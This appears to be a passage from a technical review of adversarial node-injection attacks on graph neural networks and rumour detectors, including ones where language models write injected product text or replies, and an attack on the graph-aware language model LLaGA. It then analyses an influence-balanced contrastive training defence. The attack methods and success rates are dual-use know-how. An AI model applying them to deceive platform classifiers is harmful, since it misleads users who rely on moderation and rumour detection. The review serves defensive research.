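Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, limited the attacker to adding one node with one link for each target. Their first method, OPTI, optimises the new node's features and link together, starting over for each target. It made a GCN misclassify 100% of the nodes in a Reddit network, 98.60% in a network of products bought together, and 94.98% in the citation network Citeseer. Because repeating the optimisation for each target is slow, they also trained a network called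 G-NIA to produce the node and its link directly. G-NIA is about 500 times faster and reached misclassification rates of 99.9% on the Reddit network and 98.8% on the product network.

Tao and colleagues present OPTI as a way to explore the most such an attack can achieve, so these 2021 figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. The limit on content was also loose. In the datasets with continuous features, each feature only had to stay between the lowest and highest values among existing nodes, so a vector can meet the limit in every entry and still not correspond to anything a person would write.

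### Learning from the target's answers

An attack prepared on a surrogate may fail if the surrogate differs too much from the target. *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and needs no surrogate. One part of its attack, G2A2C, generates a new node's features, and another chooses the node's link. The attack then queries the target model. The reward is the rise in the target's loss after the link is added, with a bonus if the label changes. A third part predicts the total reward, so that training can favour moves that did better than expected.

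The attacker doesn't need to know how the target model works, but does need its class probabilities for a series of trial graphs. A platform that showed only the final label, or limited the number of queries, would make the attack harder.

Ju and colleagues also allowed one injected node and one link per target node. They trained G-NIA on a surrogate model and G2A2C by querying the target model. The table gives the share of nodes that a two-layer GCN misclassified, including those it got wrong without an attack.

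| Dataset | Features | No attack | G-NIA | G2A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0 or 1 | 18.4% | 24.3% | 36.3% |
| Citeseer | 0 or 1 | 21.1% | 36.5% | 49.4% |
| Amazon Photo | 0 or 1 | 17.8% | 25.2% | 33.6% |
| Amazon Computers | 0 or 1 | 24.4% | 34.4% | 42.2% |
| PubMed | continuous | 21.9% | 68.3% | 74.1% |
| Wiki-CS | continuous | 21.3% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| ogbn-products | continuous | 24.3% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
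| Reddit | continuous | 8.5% | 94.6% | 98.7% |

Single-node injection still almost always succeeds on two of the datasets, but its success rates on Citeseer are far below OPTI's 94.98%. The type of features seems to matter more than the choice of attack. An attacker can set each continuous feature to any value in a range, but a 0-or-1 feature can only mark something, such as a word, as present or absent.

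The datasets also differ in other ways, but a closely related experiment on PubMed supports the same conclusion. In *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the attack could only produce 0-or-1 features. One injected node per target lowered a GCN's accuracy from 79.0% to 61.3%, and three lowered it to 52.8%. G2A2C, a later attack with continuous features, lowered accuracy on PubMed to 25.9% with one node and one link. G2A2C had other improvements, so the features may not explain the whole difference. Still, an attacker who can choose any feature vector can apparently do more with one node than an attacker limited to 0-or-1 features can with three.

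### Injected nodes that blend in

A defender may notice injected nodes and remove them. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier attacks made this easy because they often gave new nodes features unlike those of real nodes and gave every new node the same number of links. GANI gives each injected node the degree of a randomly chosen existing node, up to twice the average, and the features most common in one class. A genetic algorithm then searches for the links. It starts with random sets of links, keeps those that cause the most errors in a surrogate model, recombines and alters them, and repeats.

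GANI is a poisoning attack, so the GNN trains on the altered graph. On Cora, adding 5% more nodes (about 124) reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83.60% to 77.25%. When Fang and colleagues gave the attacker the true labels instead of the surrogate model's predictions, accuracy fell to 74.92%. These 2022 results are for small citation networks and can't be compared directly with the test-time results above.

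Blending in is difficult because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to be similar. Fang and colleagues measure it as the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. In their four datasets, the average is between 0.87 and 0.91. GNNs benefit from this because a typical neighbour is good evidence of a node's label. When several sets of links cause the same number of errors, GANI picks the set that lowers homophily most.

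Suppose a node has $n$ neighbours and homophily $h$. One injected neighbour with a different label lowers its homophily by

$$h - \frac{hn}{n+1} = \frac{h}{n+1}$$

If a node's only neighbour shares its label, adding a neighbour with a different label lowers its homophily from 1 to 0.5. With 19 such neighbours, the drop is only to 0.95. GANI's tie-break therefore favours poorly connected nodes, much as TDGIA's score does, and Fang and colleagues found that GANI tended to link to them.

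But a drop in homophily is also a clue for the defender. If most genuine links join similar nodes, a link between very different ones is suspicious. A defence called Jaccard therefore deletes links between dissimilar nodes before a GCN processes the graph. Against GANI on Cora, it raised accuracy only from 77.25% to 78.35%, perhaps because features that are common in a class overlap with those of many papers.

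Other attacks make a point of preserving homophily. HAO, by Chen and colleagues (2022), limits how far an attack may change the homophily of the nodes it links to. This protects the attack from defences that look for dissimilar neighbours, but it has a cost. If a node's new vector is the plain average of $n$ values with mean $m$, then an extra value $y$ shifts it by

$$\frac{y - m}{n + 1}$$

The difference $y - m$ determines how much harm the injected node does, and a similarity filter measures the same difference. An attacker who makes the injected node more like its neighbours therefore does less damage per node. Fang and colleagues add that an attack can preserve homophily and still stand out in other ways, such as its number of links or the range of its features.

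### Content that has to be readable

The attacks described so far choose feature vectors directly. On a social network, an attacker instead posts text, which the platform's software converts into a vector. Injecting nodes at the text level means finding words whose vector disrupts the model's predictions, which is harder because most vectors don't correspond to any sensible text.

*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the text of injected nodes. Its attack, ATAG-LLM, works on product networks, where each node is an item with a written description and links join items that customers often buy or view together. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes several descriptions that suit the product category but differ from those of the target and its most important neighbour. The attack keeps the one whose vector is least similar to the vectors of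 those two descriptions. It still trains a small surrogate model to estimate which neighbours are important, but does not need the surrogate's gradients to write the text.

Lyu and colleagues compared the attack with four others on an ordinary GCN and on EGNNGuard, a model designed to resist obvious breaks in homophily. The model had labelled every target correctly before the attack. Each figure is the share of targets misclassified after the attacker added up to 20 nodes with one link each.

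| Attack | Content | Books, GCN | Books, EGNNGuard | Fitness, GCN | Fitness, EGNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | vectors | 42.7% | 17.1% | 41.3% | 5.9% |
| G2A2C | vectors | 33.3% | 30.9% | 69.9% | 34.2% |
| WTGIA | text | 20.0% | 14.0% | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Random text by a language model | text | 36.7% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 78.5% |
| ATAG-LLM | text | 36.2% | 51.2% | 91.1% | 93.9% |

ATAG-LLM was very effective on the fitness products with only five injected nodes (73.2% on the GCN and 78.9% on EGNNGuard). On the history books, it did worse against the GCN than TDGIA, and half a point worse than random text on the right topic. Lyu and colleagues suggest that random text can end up far from the target when descriptions are long. Book descriptions average 228 words, compared with 22 for fitness products. Selecting text carefully seems to help mainly when the text has to be short, as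 it usually does in replies.

EGNNGuard greatly reduced the success of TDGIA, which injects artificial vectors, as expected. But both kinds of attack that used a language model to write on-topic text succeeded more often against EGNNGuard than against the undefended GCN. On the fitness products, the success rate of random text rose from 42.3% to 78.5%. Lyu and colleagues attribute ATAG-LLM's success to its being hard to detect. That could explain why the defence failed to help, but not why the defended model did worse than the GCN.

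Lyu and colleagues also found that text copied from existing nodes fooled both models more often when it was less similar to the target. With random vectors, by contrast, success against EGNNGuard fell sharply once similarity dropped below a certain level. So real text on a relevant topic may be able to differ quite a lot from the target without triggering the defence.

WTGIA (Lei and colleagues, 2024) first works out which words an injected node should contain, then has a language model turn them into text. The attack relies on a surrogate model, and Lyu and colleagues allowed the attacker only a small set of labels to train one, which may help explain WTGIA's poor results in the table.

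In a different experiment, WTGIA was one of the strongest attacks. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, added nodes before training to attack GNNs whose features come from a language model. On PubMed, with a budget of 5%, WTGIA lowered accuracy from 71.65% to 43.10%, while their own attack, GraphTextack, lowered it to 42.05%. On Wiki-CS, WTGIA did slightly better than GraphTextack. Attack rankings evidently depend a great deal on what the attacker knows and whether the classifier trains on the injected nodes.

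GraphTextack queries the target model instead of using a surrogate. It runs an evolutionary search over links and content together, scoring each candidate by how far it shifts the predictions within two links and by its PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. PageRank seems to contribute little. When Ma and colleagues removed it from the score, accuracy on Wiki-CS after the attack was 61.97% instead of 61.35%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When they removed the shift in predictions, accuracy was 66.83%.

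GraphTextack chooses a class for each injected node and samples features from existing nodes of that class. It writes no new text, so its results don't show what an attacker could do with sentences written for the purpose. They do suggest that ordinary content can lower accuracy when it is put in the wrong place. A simple comparison attack that links new nodes to popular ones lowered PubMed accuracy to 50.97%, a drop about 70% as large as GraphTextack's.

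### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems give the graph to a language model, which assigns the labels itself. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these systems and found a weakness specific to one, LLaGA. LLaGA describes a node by listing a sample of its neighbours in a template with a fixed number of slots, for instance ten. If the node has fewer neighbours, placeholders fill the remaining slots.

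Olatunji and colleagues filled the empty slots with unrelated but well-connected nodes from elsewhere in the graph. At test time, this lowered LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 0.89 to 0.30. When they altered the training data instead, accuracy fell only to 0.82. The attack appears to add links to existing nodes rather than create new ones, but someone who can create accounts or documents might exploit the same slots.

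The number of empty slots doesn't fully explain the damage. Nodes average 4.0 links in Cora and 4.5 in PubMed, so both datasets leave many slots empty. Yet on PubMed the same attack only lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.76.

### Replies in a propagation tree

HMIA-LLM, a message injection attack by Luo and colleagues, applies these ideas to rumour detection. A language model writes replies that are unlike the source post, and the attack attaches them to messages with high degree-based influence scores until the predicted label flips. As in text-level injection generally, the injected content is text that a person could post.

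HMIA-LLM's placement rule selects messages that have many links or whose neighbours do, whereas TDGIA's selects nodes with few links. The two tasks may explain the difference. An attacker trying to change one node's label wants that node to have few other neighbours, but one trying to change a whole conversation's label might prefer a message with many links, which passes the effect on to many others.

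However, an injected reply doesn't always get more weight when its parent already has many replies. In the star-shaped tree, a reply nested under another reply had more weight after one layer than the direct replies to the source post. Because the source post has many replies, a new reply to it has a wider reach but is also diluted.

Whether high-scoring messages are the best places to attack depends on the trained detector. In BiGCN, for example, a reply that alters the source post's vector could affect the entire tree, because BiGCN appends that vector to every node's vector.

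The rule can fail in the bridge conversation. Messages 1 and 3 tie for the highest degree-based score (2 each) because the score ignores what the messages contain, but the injected reply flips the label only under message 1. Message 3 strongly disputes the claim, so when the reply is placed under it, the GNN averages the two and the reply's value rises from 0 to 0.45.

If the attacker starts with message 3, the extra reply raises that message's score to 3, so the next reply goes there too. The output then falls to 0.493 and the label flips. The attacker has used two messages instead of one, which is still a small part of its budget of 50. Repeatedly replying to the same message could matter more to a defender, since a sudden cluster of similar replies may be easier to notice than the same number spread out.

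Making the replies unlike the source post is also an imprecise way to choose their content, because it doesn't specify how they should differ. In the bridge conversation, the source post scores 0 on the scale of how strongly a message disputes the claim. The reply least like it on that scale would score 1, and injecting it would push the classifier towards "rumour", the label the attacker wants to avoid. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so a reply can also differ from the source post in ways unrelated to disputing the claim. An attacker with the target's gradients could calculate which differences help, but a black-box attacker has to find them by trial and error.

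Stopping when the label flips makes up for part of this imprecision, because the attacker can add replies until the combination works and adds no more than necessary. The attacker must see the detector's label after each step or use a surrogate's label instead. Stopping early is risky with a surrogate, because the attack ends when the surrogate's output has only just crossed the threshold, and a target with a slightly different threshold may still give the correct label.

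With this stopping rule and a budget of 50 messages, an attack counts as a success whether the tree flips after one message or after 50, though the second attack takes much more effort and is more visible. Reporting accuracy at several budgets, or the number of messages used per tree, would distinguish the two cases.

A defender could detect injected replies in a conversation by their low homophily, as in a citation network, but filtering would be harder because genuine replies often share little with the post above them. In the bridge conversation, message 4 ("Same here, it's open.") has no word in common with the source post, yet it's among the best evidence that the claim is false. Removing every reply unlike the source post would remove such messages along with the injected ones.

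### Fake shares and borrowed comments

Some attacks on these detectors need no new text. *A general black box adversarial attack* (Zhu et al., 2024) adds fake social interactions by having accounts the attacker controls share chosen posts. These shares enter the platform's sharing records, so they can end up in the graph however the platform builds it, but the attacker has less control over exactly which links appear.

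An attacker can also reuse comments that people have already written, as Koren and colleagues (2025) do by transferring real comments to the content under attack. The attacker needs no language model to write them, and a filter for machine-written text should not flag them. However, the attacker is limited to existing comments, and one that fits its original conversation may look out of place in another. Song and colleagues' adversarial reply generator writes new replies, and it is used in training as well as in attacks.

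## Training with high- and low-influence nodes masked

Influence-balanced training adapts SIWCon, Zhan and colleagues' method for evening out the influence of words. Zhang and colleagues kept SIWCon's goal and main loss function but changed how it ranks and hides its inputs.

### From words to messages

SIWCon ranks the words of each training sentence by gradient, treating the top 40% as important and the bottom 40% as unimportant. It then makes two shortened versions of the sentence, removing randomly chosen important words from one and randomly chosen unimportant words from the other.

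In the ten-word review "The plot drags, but the lead actor is absolutely superb", the four most important words might be "superb", "absolutely", "drags" and "but", and the four least important might be "the" (twice), "is" and "lead". One training pass could remove "superb" and "but", and the next only "drags", so the classifier trains on many versions of the sentence with different words missing. The ranking can also change during training, because the gradient depends on the classifier's current parameters. If "superb" loses influence, another word can replace it in the top four.

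The goal is for both kinds of removal to cost the classifier the same amount of confidence. For a tree $G$, Zhang and colleagues' version is

$$\min_\theta \left\lVert Q_{\text{high}} - Q_{\text{low}} \right\rVert, \qquad Q_{\text{high}} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(G) - P(G^{\text{high}})\right], \qquad Q_{\text{low}} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(G) - P(G^{\text{low}})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's parameters and $P$ for the probabilities it gives to the classes. $G^{\text{high}}$ is a copy of the tree with its high-influence messages hidden (the high-masked copy), and $G^{\text{low}}$ is a copy with its low-influence messages hidden (the low-masked copy). The training program doesn't minimise this difference directly. It minimises other losses that should have a similar effect.

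One step of influence-balanced training goes as follows:

1. Score every message in a tree with the degree-based influence score. The score depends only on the links, so the program can do this once, before training starts.
2. Select the 10% of messages with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest. That means about 111 messages at each end of the average Twitter tree.
3. Make the high-masked copy and the low-masked copy.
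4. Run the original and both copies through the same detector, which produces three graph vectors and three predictions.
5. Calculate a classification loss from the predictions and a contrastive loss from the graph vectors.
6. Adjust the detector's parameters to reduce the weighted total, and go on to the next batch of trees.

The masks are used only during training. The finished detector processes complete trees and has the same size and speed as one trained without masks. Training takes longer because the detector processes every tree three times, though ranking nodes by the degree-based score avoids calculating gradients for the ranking.

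Zhang and colleagues do not fully specify step 3. They mostly describe the chosen messages as masked, but in one place as removed. *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep* (Cui and Jia, 2025) defines masking more exactly for the same kind of tree, as replacing a message's features with zeros while keeping its links. The choice can matter, since blanking message 2 in the bridge conversation lowered the result and deleting it raised the result.

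It is also unclear whether the masking is random. Zhang and colleagues' notation, like SIWCon's, indicates that each copy is drawn at random, but they describe hiding the whole top or bottom 10% of nodes. If that description is right, the detector would see the same two copies of a tree in every pass, because the links don't change during training. SIWCon's random removals give much more variety.

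### What the contrastive loss compares

A contrastive loss is computed from similarities between vectors. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used one in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* to train image networks without labels. They made two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trained the network to give the two versions, called a positive pair, similar vectors. The other images in the batch, the group of examples processed together, serve as negatives, and the network learns to give them vectors different from the pair's.

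In influence-balanced training, the altered versions are the masked copies. If $s_i$ is the graph vector of tree $i$, its contrastive loss is

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s_i^{\text{high}},\, s_i^{\text{low}})/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(s_i,\, s_i^{\text{low}})/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(s_i,\, s_i^{\text{high}})/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + \sum_{j \ne i}\left[e^{\text{sim}(s_i,\, s_j)/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(s_i,\, s_j^{\text{low}})/\tau} + e^{\text{sim}(s_i,\, s_j^{\text{high}})/\tau}\right]}$$

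Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A lower temperature $\tau$ amplifies differences in similarity.

The numerator contains three positive pairs. One compares the two masked copies with each other, to make the two kinds of masking have similar effects, which Zhang and colleagues call their first objective. The other two compare each masked copy with the original, for a second objective, that hiding either group of messages should have only a slight effect.

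The denominator compares the tree with every other tree in the batch and with both masked copies of each. It also contains $e^{1/\tau}$, which comes from comparing the tree's vector with itself.

Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the batch contains two trees. The table gives made-up similarities for one of them.

| Pair | Similarity | $e^{\text{sim}/0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| High-masked and low-masked copies | 0.80 | 4.95 |
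| Original and low-masked copy | 0.90 | 6.05 |
| Original and high-masked copy | 0.85 | 5.47 |
| Original and itself | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Original and the other tree | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| Original and the other tree's low-masked copy | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Original and the other tree's high-masked copy | 0.15 | 1.35 |

The first three values add up to 16.48, and the last four to 11.45. The loss is −ln(16.48 / 11.45), or about −0.36.

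The loss can be negative because the positive pairs in the formula above appear only in the numerator, so the fraction can exceed 1. Most classification losses can't fall below zero, and neither can the one Chen and colleagues used, because its denominator includes the positive pair, which keeps the fraction from exceeding 1. In the formula above, each of the three terms in the numerator is at most $e^{1/\tau}$, and the denominator is always larger than $e^{1/\tau}$, so the loss can approach −ln 3, about −1.10, but can't go below it. If the denominator held the three positive pairs in place of the tree's comparison with itself, the loss in the example would be 0.22. The sign doesn't affect training, which depends only on how the loss changes as the parameters change.

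Leaving the positive pairs out of the denominator can help. *Decoupled Contrastive Learning* (Yeh, Hong and colleagues, 2021) showed that including them multiplies every gradient by a common factor, which shrinks when the positive pair is already similar or the negatives are few. With the similarities in the table, that factor would be 4.06 / 20.54, or about 0.2, so the network would learn from this tree at about a fifth of the rate. Removing the positive pair raised accuracy on ImageNet from 61.8% to 65.9% with batches of 256, but only from 65.1% to 66.1% with batches of 1,024. The change helps most with small batches, so it may suit large propagation trees. But the paper's denominator contains only negatives and does not compare the original with itself.

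### Why the loss needs negatives

Without negatives, the detector could minimise the contrastive loss by giving every tree the same vector, which researchers call collapse. All three positive similarities would be 1 and the loss would be −1.10, its minimum, but the vectors would contain no information about the trees.

Negatives discourage collapse by increasing its loss. If all vectors in a batch of $B$ trees are identical, the loss is $\ln\left((3B-2)/3\right)$. This is 0.29 for two trees, compared with −0.36 in the example, and 3.44 for 32 trees. Some image methods, such as BYOL and SimSiam, avoid collapse without negatives, but they use different network designs and training objectives.

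In influence-balanced training, the classification loss also helps prevent all trees from getting the same vector, because rumours and non-rumours need different predictions. That loss alone would still let all rumours share one vector and all non-rumours another. The contrastive loss discourages this by pushing each tree's vector away from its negatives, the other trees in the batch. The Twitter and Weibo collections are split almost evenly between rumours and non-rumours, so about half of the negatives in a typical batch have the same label as the tree they are pushed away from. The detector can satisfy both losses if the vectors differ in ways that don't affect the label, but the two losses may also interfere with each other.

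Zhan and colleagues found that with larger batches, SIWCon reduced clean accuracy less and tended to improve robustness more. They suggest the reason is that larger batches supply more negatives. They used batches of 32 sentences except when testing batch size. Zhang and colleagues don't report a batch size, and trees with tens of thousands of posts could make large batches difficult on the single 24-gigabyte graphics card they used.

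They also don't report a temperature, which affects the loss in two ways. First, it changes how strongly the loss pulls each of the three positive pairs together. The program adds the pairs' terms before taking the logarithm, so the most similar pair gets the strongest pull. At a temperature of 0.5, the three pairs in the example get fairly even shares of the pull: 30%, 37% and 33%. At 0.01, the pair made up of the original and the low-masked copy gets more than 99%. Training would then work almost entirely on making the detector ignore low-scoring messages and do little to reduce its dependence on high-scoring ones.

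The temperature also determines how much the negatives count against the fixed term $e^{1/\tau}$. In a batch of 32 trees, each tree has 93 negatives. At a temperature of 0.01, they outweigh the fixed term only if their similarity to the tree is above about 0.95, so they can prevent complete collapse but do little to spread the trees out. At 0.05 the threshold is about 0.77, and at 1.5 the negatives outweigh the fixed term at any similarity. Zhan and colleagues used these three temperatures for three different text models, so the formula's effect differed between their experiments. Without the temperature, we can't tell which effect it has in Zhang and colleagues' detectors.

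### Very small weights

The complete loss for influence-balanced training is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{sup}}(G) + \alpha_1\left[L_{\text{sup}}(G^{\text{high}}) + L_{\text{sup}}(G^{\text{low}})\right] + \alpha_2 L_{\text{con}}(G)$$

where $L_{\text{sup}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss over the batch. The first term trains the detector to label complete trees correctly. The terms weighted by $\alpha_1$ train it to give the same correct label when either group of messages is missing. SIWCon has no such terms and simply adds a weighted contrastive loss to the classification loss.

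The weights that Zhang and colleagues chose are tiny:

| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$, classification of masked copies | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| $\alpha_2$, contrastive loss | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Suppose the detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on a complete Twitter tree but only 0.5 on a masked copy. The gradient of the classification loss is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, so it is much larger for the copy (0.5) than for the complete tree (0.001). But multiplying by $\alpha_1$ reduces the copy's contribution to 0.000005, which is 200 times smaller than the complete tree's.

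The contrastive loss also contributes little to the total loss on Weibo, where its weight is 0.0001. In the two-tree example, a contrastive loss of −0.36 is 0.65 lower than the loss under complete collapse. At that weight, avoiding collapse lowers the total loss about as much as raising the detector's confidence in the right label from 0.9 to 0.90006.

Small weights don't necessarily mean a small effect, though. The pull on the vectors is proportional to $\alpha_2/\tau$, so a low temperature can make up for a low weight. Zhan and colleagues' settings for SIWCon vary enormously by this measure:

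| Text model | Weight ($\alpha$) | Temperature ($\tau$) | $\alpha/\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.2 | 0.01 | 120 |
| TextCNN | 1.2 | 0.05 | 24 |
| BERT | 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.003 |

BERT had the lowest ratio, yet its accuracy under attack on the film reviews still rose substantially. If Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, their ratio would be 0.02 on Twitter, higher than BERT's, and 0.0002 on Weibo, about one-seventeenth of BERT's. Small weights can also matter more late in training. Once the detector labels nearly all its training trees with high confidence, the classification loss has almost no gradient, while the contrastive loss may still have a substantial one.

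This makes it fairly plausible that the contrastive loss has an effect on Twitter, but much less plausible that the masked classification terms do. On Weibo, I would expect a detector trained with both weights at 0.0001 to differ little from an ordinary one unless the temperature was very low. However, Zhang and colleagues report that removing the contrastive loss lowers accuracy on both datasets.

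### Ranking messages by degree

SIWCon's gradient ranking depends on the classifier being trained, whereas the degree-based score depends only on the tree and so gives the same ranking for a detector that relies heavily on the source post as for one that ignores it.

The bridge conversation is too small for a 10% mask, but hiding one message at each end shows the problem. Messages 1 and 3 tie for the highest score, and messages 2 and 4 for the lowest. If the program picks messages 3 and 2, hiding the high-scoring message worsens the result by 0.26 and hiding the low-scoring one worsens it by 0.13, so meeting the goal means reducing influence at the top. If it picks messages 1 and 4, hiding the high-scoring message has no effect, because its value is already 0, and hiding the low-scoring one worsens the result by 0.19. Meeting the goal then means doing the reverse, even though the tree and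 the classifier are the same.

Ties are also common in real trees. Cui and Jia counted the replies in several collections, including the Weibo trees, and found that propagation trees are mostly wide and shallow. The average Weibo tree has 803.5 replies. About 65% of them respond directly to the source post, and fewer than one in ten of these direct replies get a reply.

Their counts can be used to estimate what the two masks would hide in a tree of average composition. The estimate combines a message's values for its neighbours by taking the maximum, and assumes that no nested reply has an unusually busy discussion beneath it.

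| Type of message | Number in the tree | Hidden in high-masked copy | Hidden in low-masked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source post | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct reply with replies | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| Direct reply without replies | 472 | 28 | 0 |
| Nested reply | 281 | 0 | 80 |

The 472 unanswered direct replies all have the same score, so the choice of which 28 to hide is arbitrary and may depend on the order in which the program stores them. The result also depends on how the program combines the values. If it takes the mean instead of the maximum, an unanswered direct reply scores 11.9 and a direct reply with three replies scores 11.1. The high-masked copy would then hide mostly unanswered replies and leave the discussions intact.

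The low-masked copy hides only nested replies, which may well be among the most informative messages in the tree. Cui and Jia argue that the useful discussion happens beneath a few direct replies. To test this, they removed growing shares of the unanswered direct replies and classified the trees with BiGCN, whose accuracy stayed steady or rose slightly.

Their own training method, RAGCL, also compares altered copies of a tree, but it aims for accuracy rather than robustness and chooses what to hide very differently. It never hides the source post. When it masks other messages, it does so with probability

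$$p_v = \frac{s_{\max} - s_v}{s_{\max} - \bar{s}} \cdot p$$

where $s_v$ is the logarithm of message $v$'s centrality, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the maximum and mean of these logarithms over the tree, and $p$ sets the overall rate. The most central message has a probability of 0, and one with average $s_v$ has a probability of $p$. RAGCL therefore mainly teaches a detector to do without peripheral messages, which may increase its reliance on central ones. Cui and Jia also found degree a relatively poor measure of centrality for this purpose and got better results with PageRank and with betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that run through a message.

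RAGCL's success on ordinary data suggests that hiding the source post and the nested discussions removes evidence that a detector needs. Influence-balanced training still need not copy RAGCL, since a defender may accept lower accuracy in exchange for robustness.

### The attacker's own ranking

HMIA-LLM, the attack by Luo and colleagues that the defence faces, chooses its targets by the same degree-based score. In the average Weibo tree, the source post scores 523 by the maximum, while a direct reply with three replies scores about 46. The attack would therefore attach every injected message to the source post, which the high-masked copy always hides. This means the defence trains the detector to cope with changes at the node the attack would target.

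This is sensible if real attackers choose their targets by degree. But it means a defence could succeed either because the detector has come to depend more evenly on all its messages, or only because it has learned to cope with disturbances at the source post. An attack that ranked messages by gradient or occlusion, or placed them at random, would help distinguish these explanations. SIWCon's results are less open to this doubt because it ranks words by gradient, while some of the attacks it was tested against rank them by occlusion.

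An attacker who knew about the masks could also avoid both ends of the ranking. The program never masks the middle 80% of messages, and the loss doesn't directly limit their influence.

### Ignoring both masks is not the same as balance

This gap in the middle also affects what the loss measures. Suppose a tree has ten messages, each with a value of 0.8, and three classifiers each take a weighted average of those values. Each mask hides one message at the top or bottom of the degree ranking by setting its value to 0.

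| How the classifier weights the messages | Confidence lost, high mask | Confidence lost, low mask | Difference | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 for the top message, 0.08 for each of the others | 0.224 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 for every message | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 for the fifth-ranked message, 0 for the others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The classifier with equal weights and the one that depends entirely on a single message both meet the goal of equal confidence loss. The objective that masking should have only a slight effect even favours the single-message classifier over the balanced one, because the output of a classifier that uses all its messages must change a little when some of them are masked.

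Training is unlikely to produce anything so extreme, since the fifth-ranked message in a tree rarely predicts the label reliably, but a milder shift of influence towards the middle of the ranking seems quite possible. SIWCon leaves less room for such a shift, because only 20% of the words are outside its two groups, and a word that gains influence can move into the top group when the program ranks the words again.

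The contrastive loss can also fall while the effects of the two masks become less alike. In the two-tree example, the low-masked copy had a similarity of 0.90 to the original and the high-masked copy had 0.85, a difference of 0.05. If training raises these to 0.99 and 0.86 and leaves the other similarities unchanged, the loss falls from −0.36 to −0.44, but the difference grows to 0.13.

Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of vectors and compares only their directions. Suppose the original tree has the graph vector (3, 0), the high-masked copy (1, 0) and the low-masked copy (2.9, 0). All three point the same way, so every positive similarity is already at its maximum of 1, and the positive pairs can't lower the contrastive loss any further. If the detector's last layer turns the first number $x$ into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-x})$, its confidence in "rumour" is 0.95 for the original,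 0.73 for the high-masked copy and 0.95 for the low-masked copy. The high-scoring messages therefore still affect the prediction far more than the low-scoring ones. The classification loss on the masked copies would counteract this, but its weight on Twitter is only 0.00001.

A more direct approach would be to add $\lVert Q_{\text{high}} - Q_{\text{low}} \rVert$ to the total loss. The detector already computes the probabilities this requires. The added term would deal with the blind spot about length, but not with the unmasked middle. The classification loss would still be necessary, because a detector that gave every tree the same probabilities would have a difference of zero.

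### Hiding messages and adding them

Both masks remove content, whereas the attacker adds it, so a detector that is unaffected by the masks can still fail when a single message is injected.

Suppose a detector gives each message a value of 1 if it looks like routine discussion of accurate news and 0 otherwise, and uses the maximum as its readout, classifying a tree as a rumour if the maximum is 0. Setting some values to 0 changes nothing in a rumour where every value is already 0, and neither does hiding a tenth of the messages with a value of 1 in a non-rumour that has hundreds of them. The detector passes both tests perfectly, yet an attacker can make it classify any rumour as a non-rumour by adding a single message with a value of 1.

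Mean readouts are less fragile, but the masks and the attack still differ in scale. In a ten-post tree, each mask hides one message, while the attacker may add 50. In the average Weibo tree, the masks hide about 80 messages in each copy, more than the attacker can add, but few of these resemble the injected ones. A message injected under the source post is an unanswered direct reply. By the estimate above, the high-masked copy hides only about 6% of such replies, and the low-masked copy hides none. Training therefore does little to teach the detector to discount injected messages.

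Masking may still help when an injected reply affects the prediction indirectly, by distorting the source post's vector. A detector that learns to keep its prediction steady when the source post's content disappears may also keep it steady when that vector is distorted.

How well training on masked copies protects against injected replies depends on the direction in which those replies move the detector's vectors. Masking always sets a message's starting vector to zero, whereas an attacker can choose text that moves the source post's vector towards "non-rumour" and keep adding replies until the label flips. Masked training prepares the detector for missing evidence rather than for the false evidence in an attacker's persuasive replies.

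## What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues attacked detectors trained with and without influence balancing and compared their accuracy. They made 18 comparisons, covering nine pairings of surrogate and target on each of two datasets. The text mentions four detectors but lists only three. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 language model, wrote the injected replies.

Luo and colleagues, who designed this attack, compared it with three others on three datasets and four detectors. Zhang and colleagues used only this attack, which wasn't designed with the masks in mind. They don't say whether they trained the surrogate with masks when the target had them. If they didn't, the attacker prepared for a detector rather different from the target.

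### Accuracy with and without the attack

The table gives nine of the 18 comparisons, including the largest and smallest gains. "Balanced" means influence-balanced training, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Surrogate | Target | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, balanced | Change | Clean, ordinary | Clean, balanced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | GACL | GACL | 0.4931 | 0.8543 | +36.12 | 0.9200 | 0.9041 | −1.59 |
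| Weibo | GARD | GACL | 0.4995 | 0.7797 | +28.02 | 0.9142 | 0.8898 | −2.44 |
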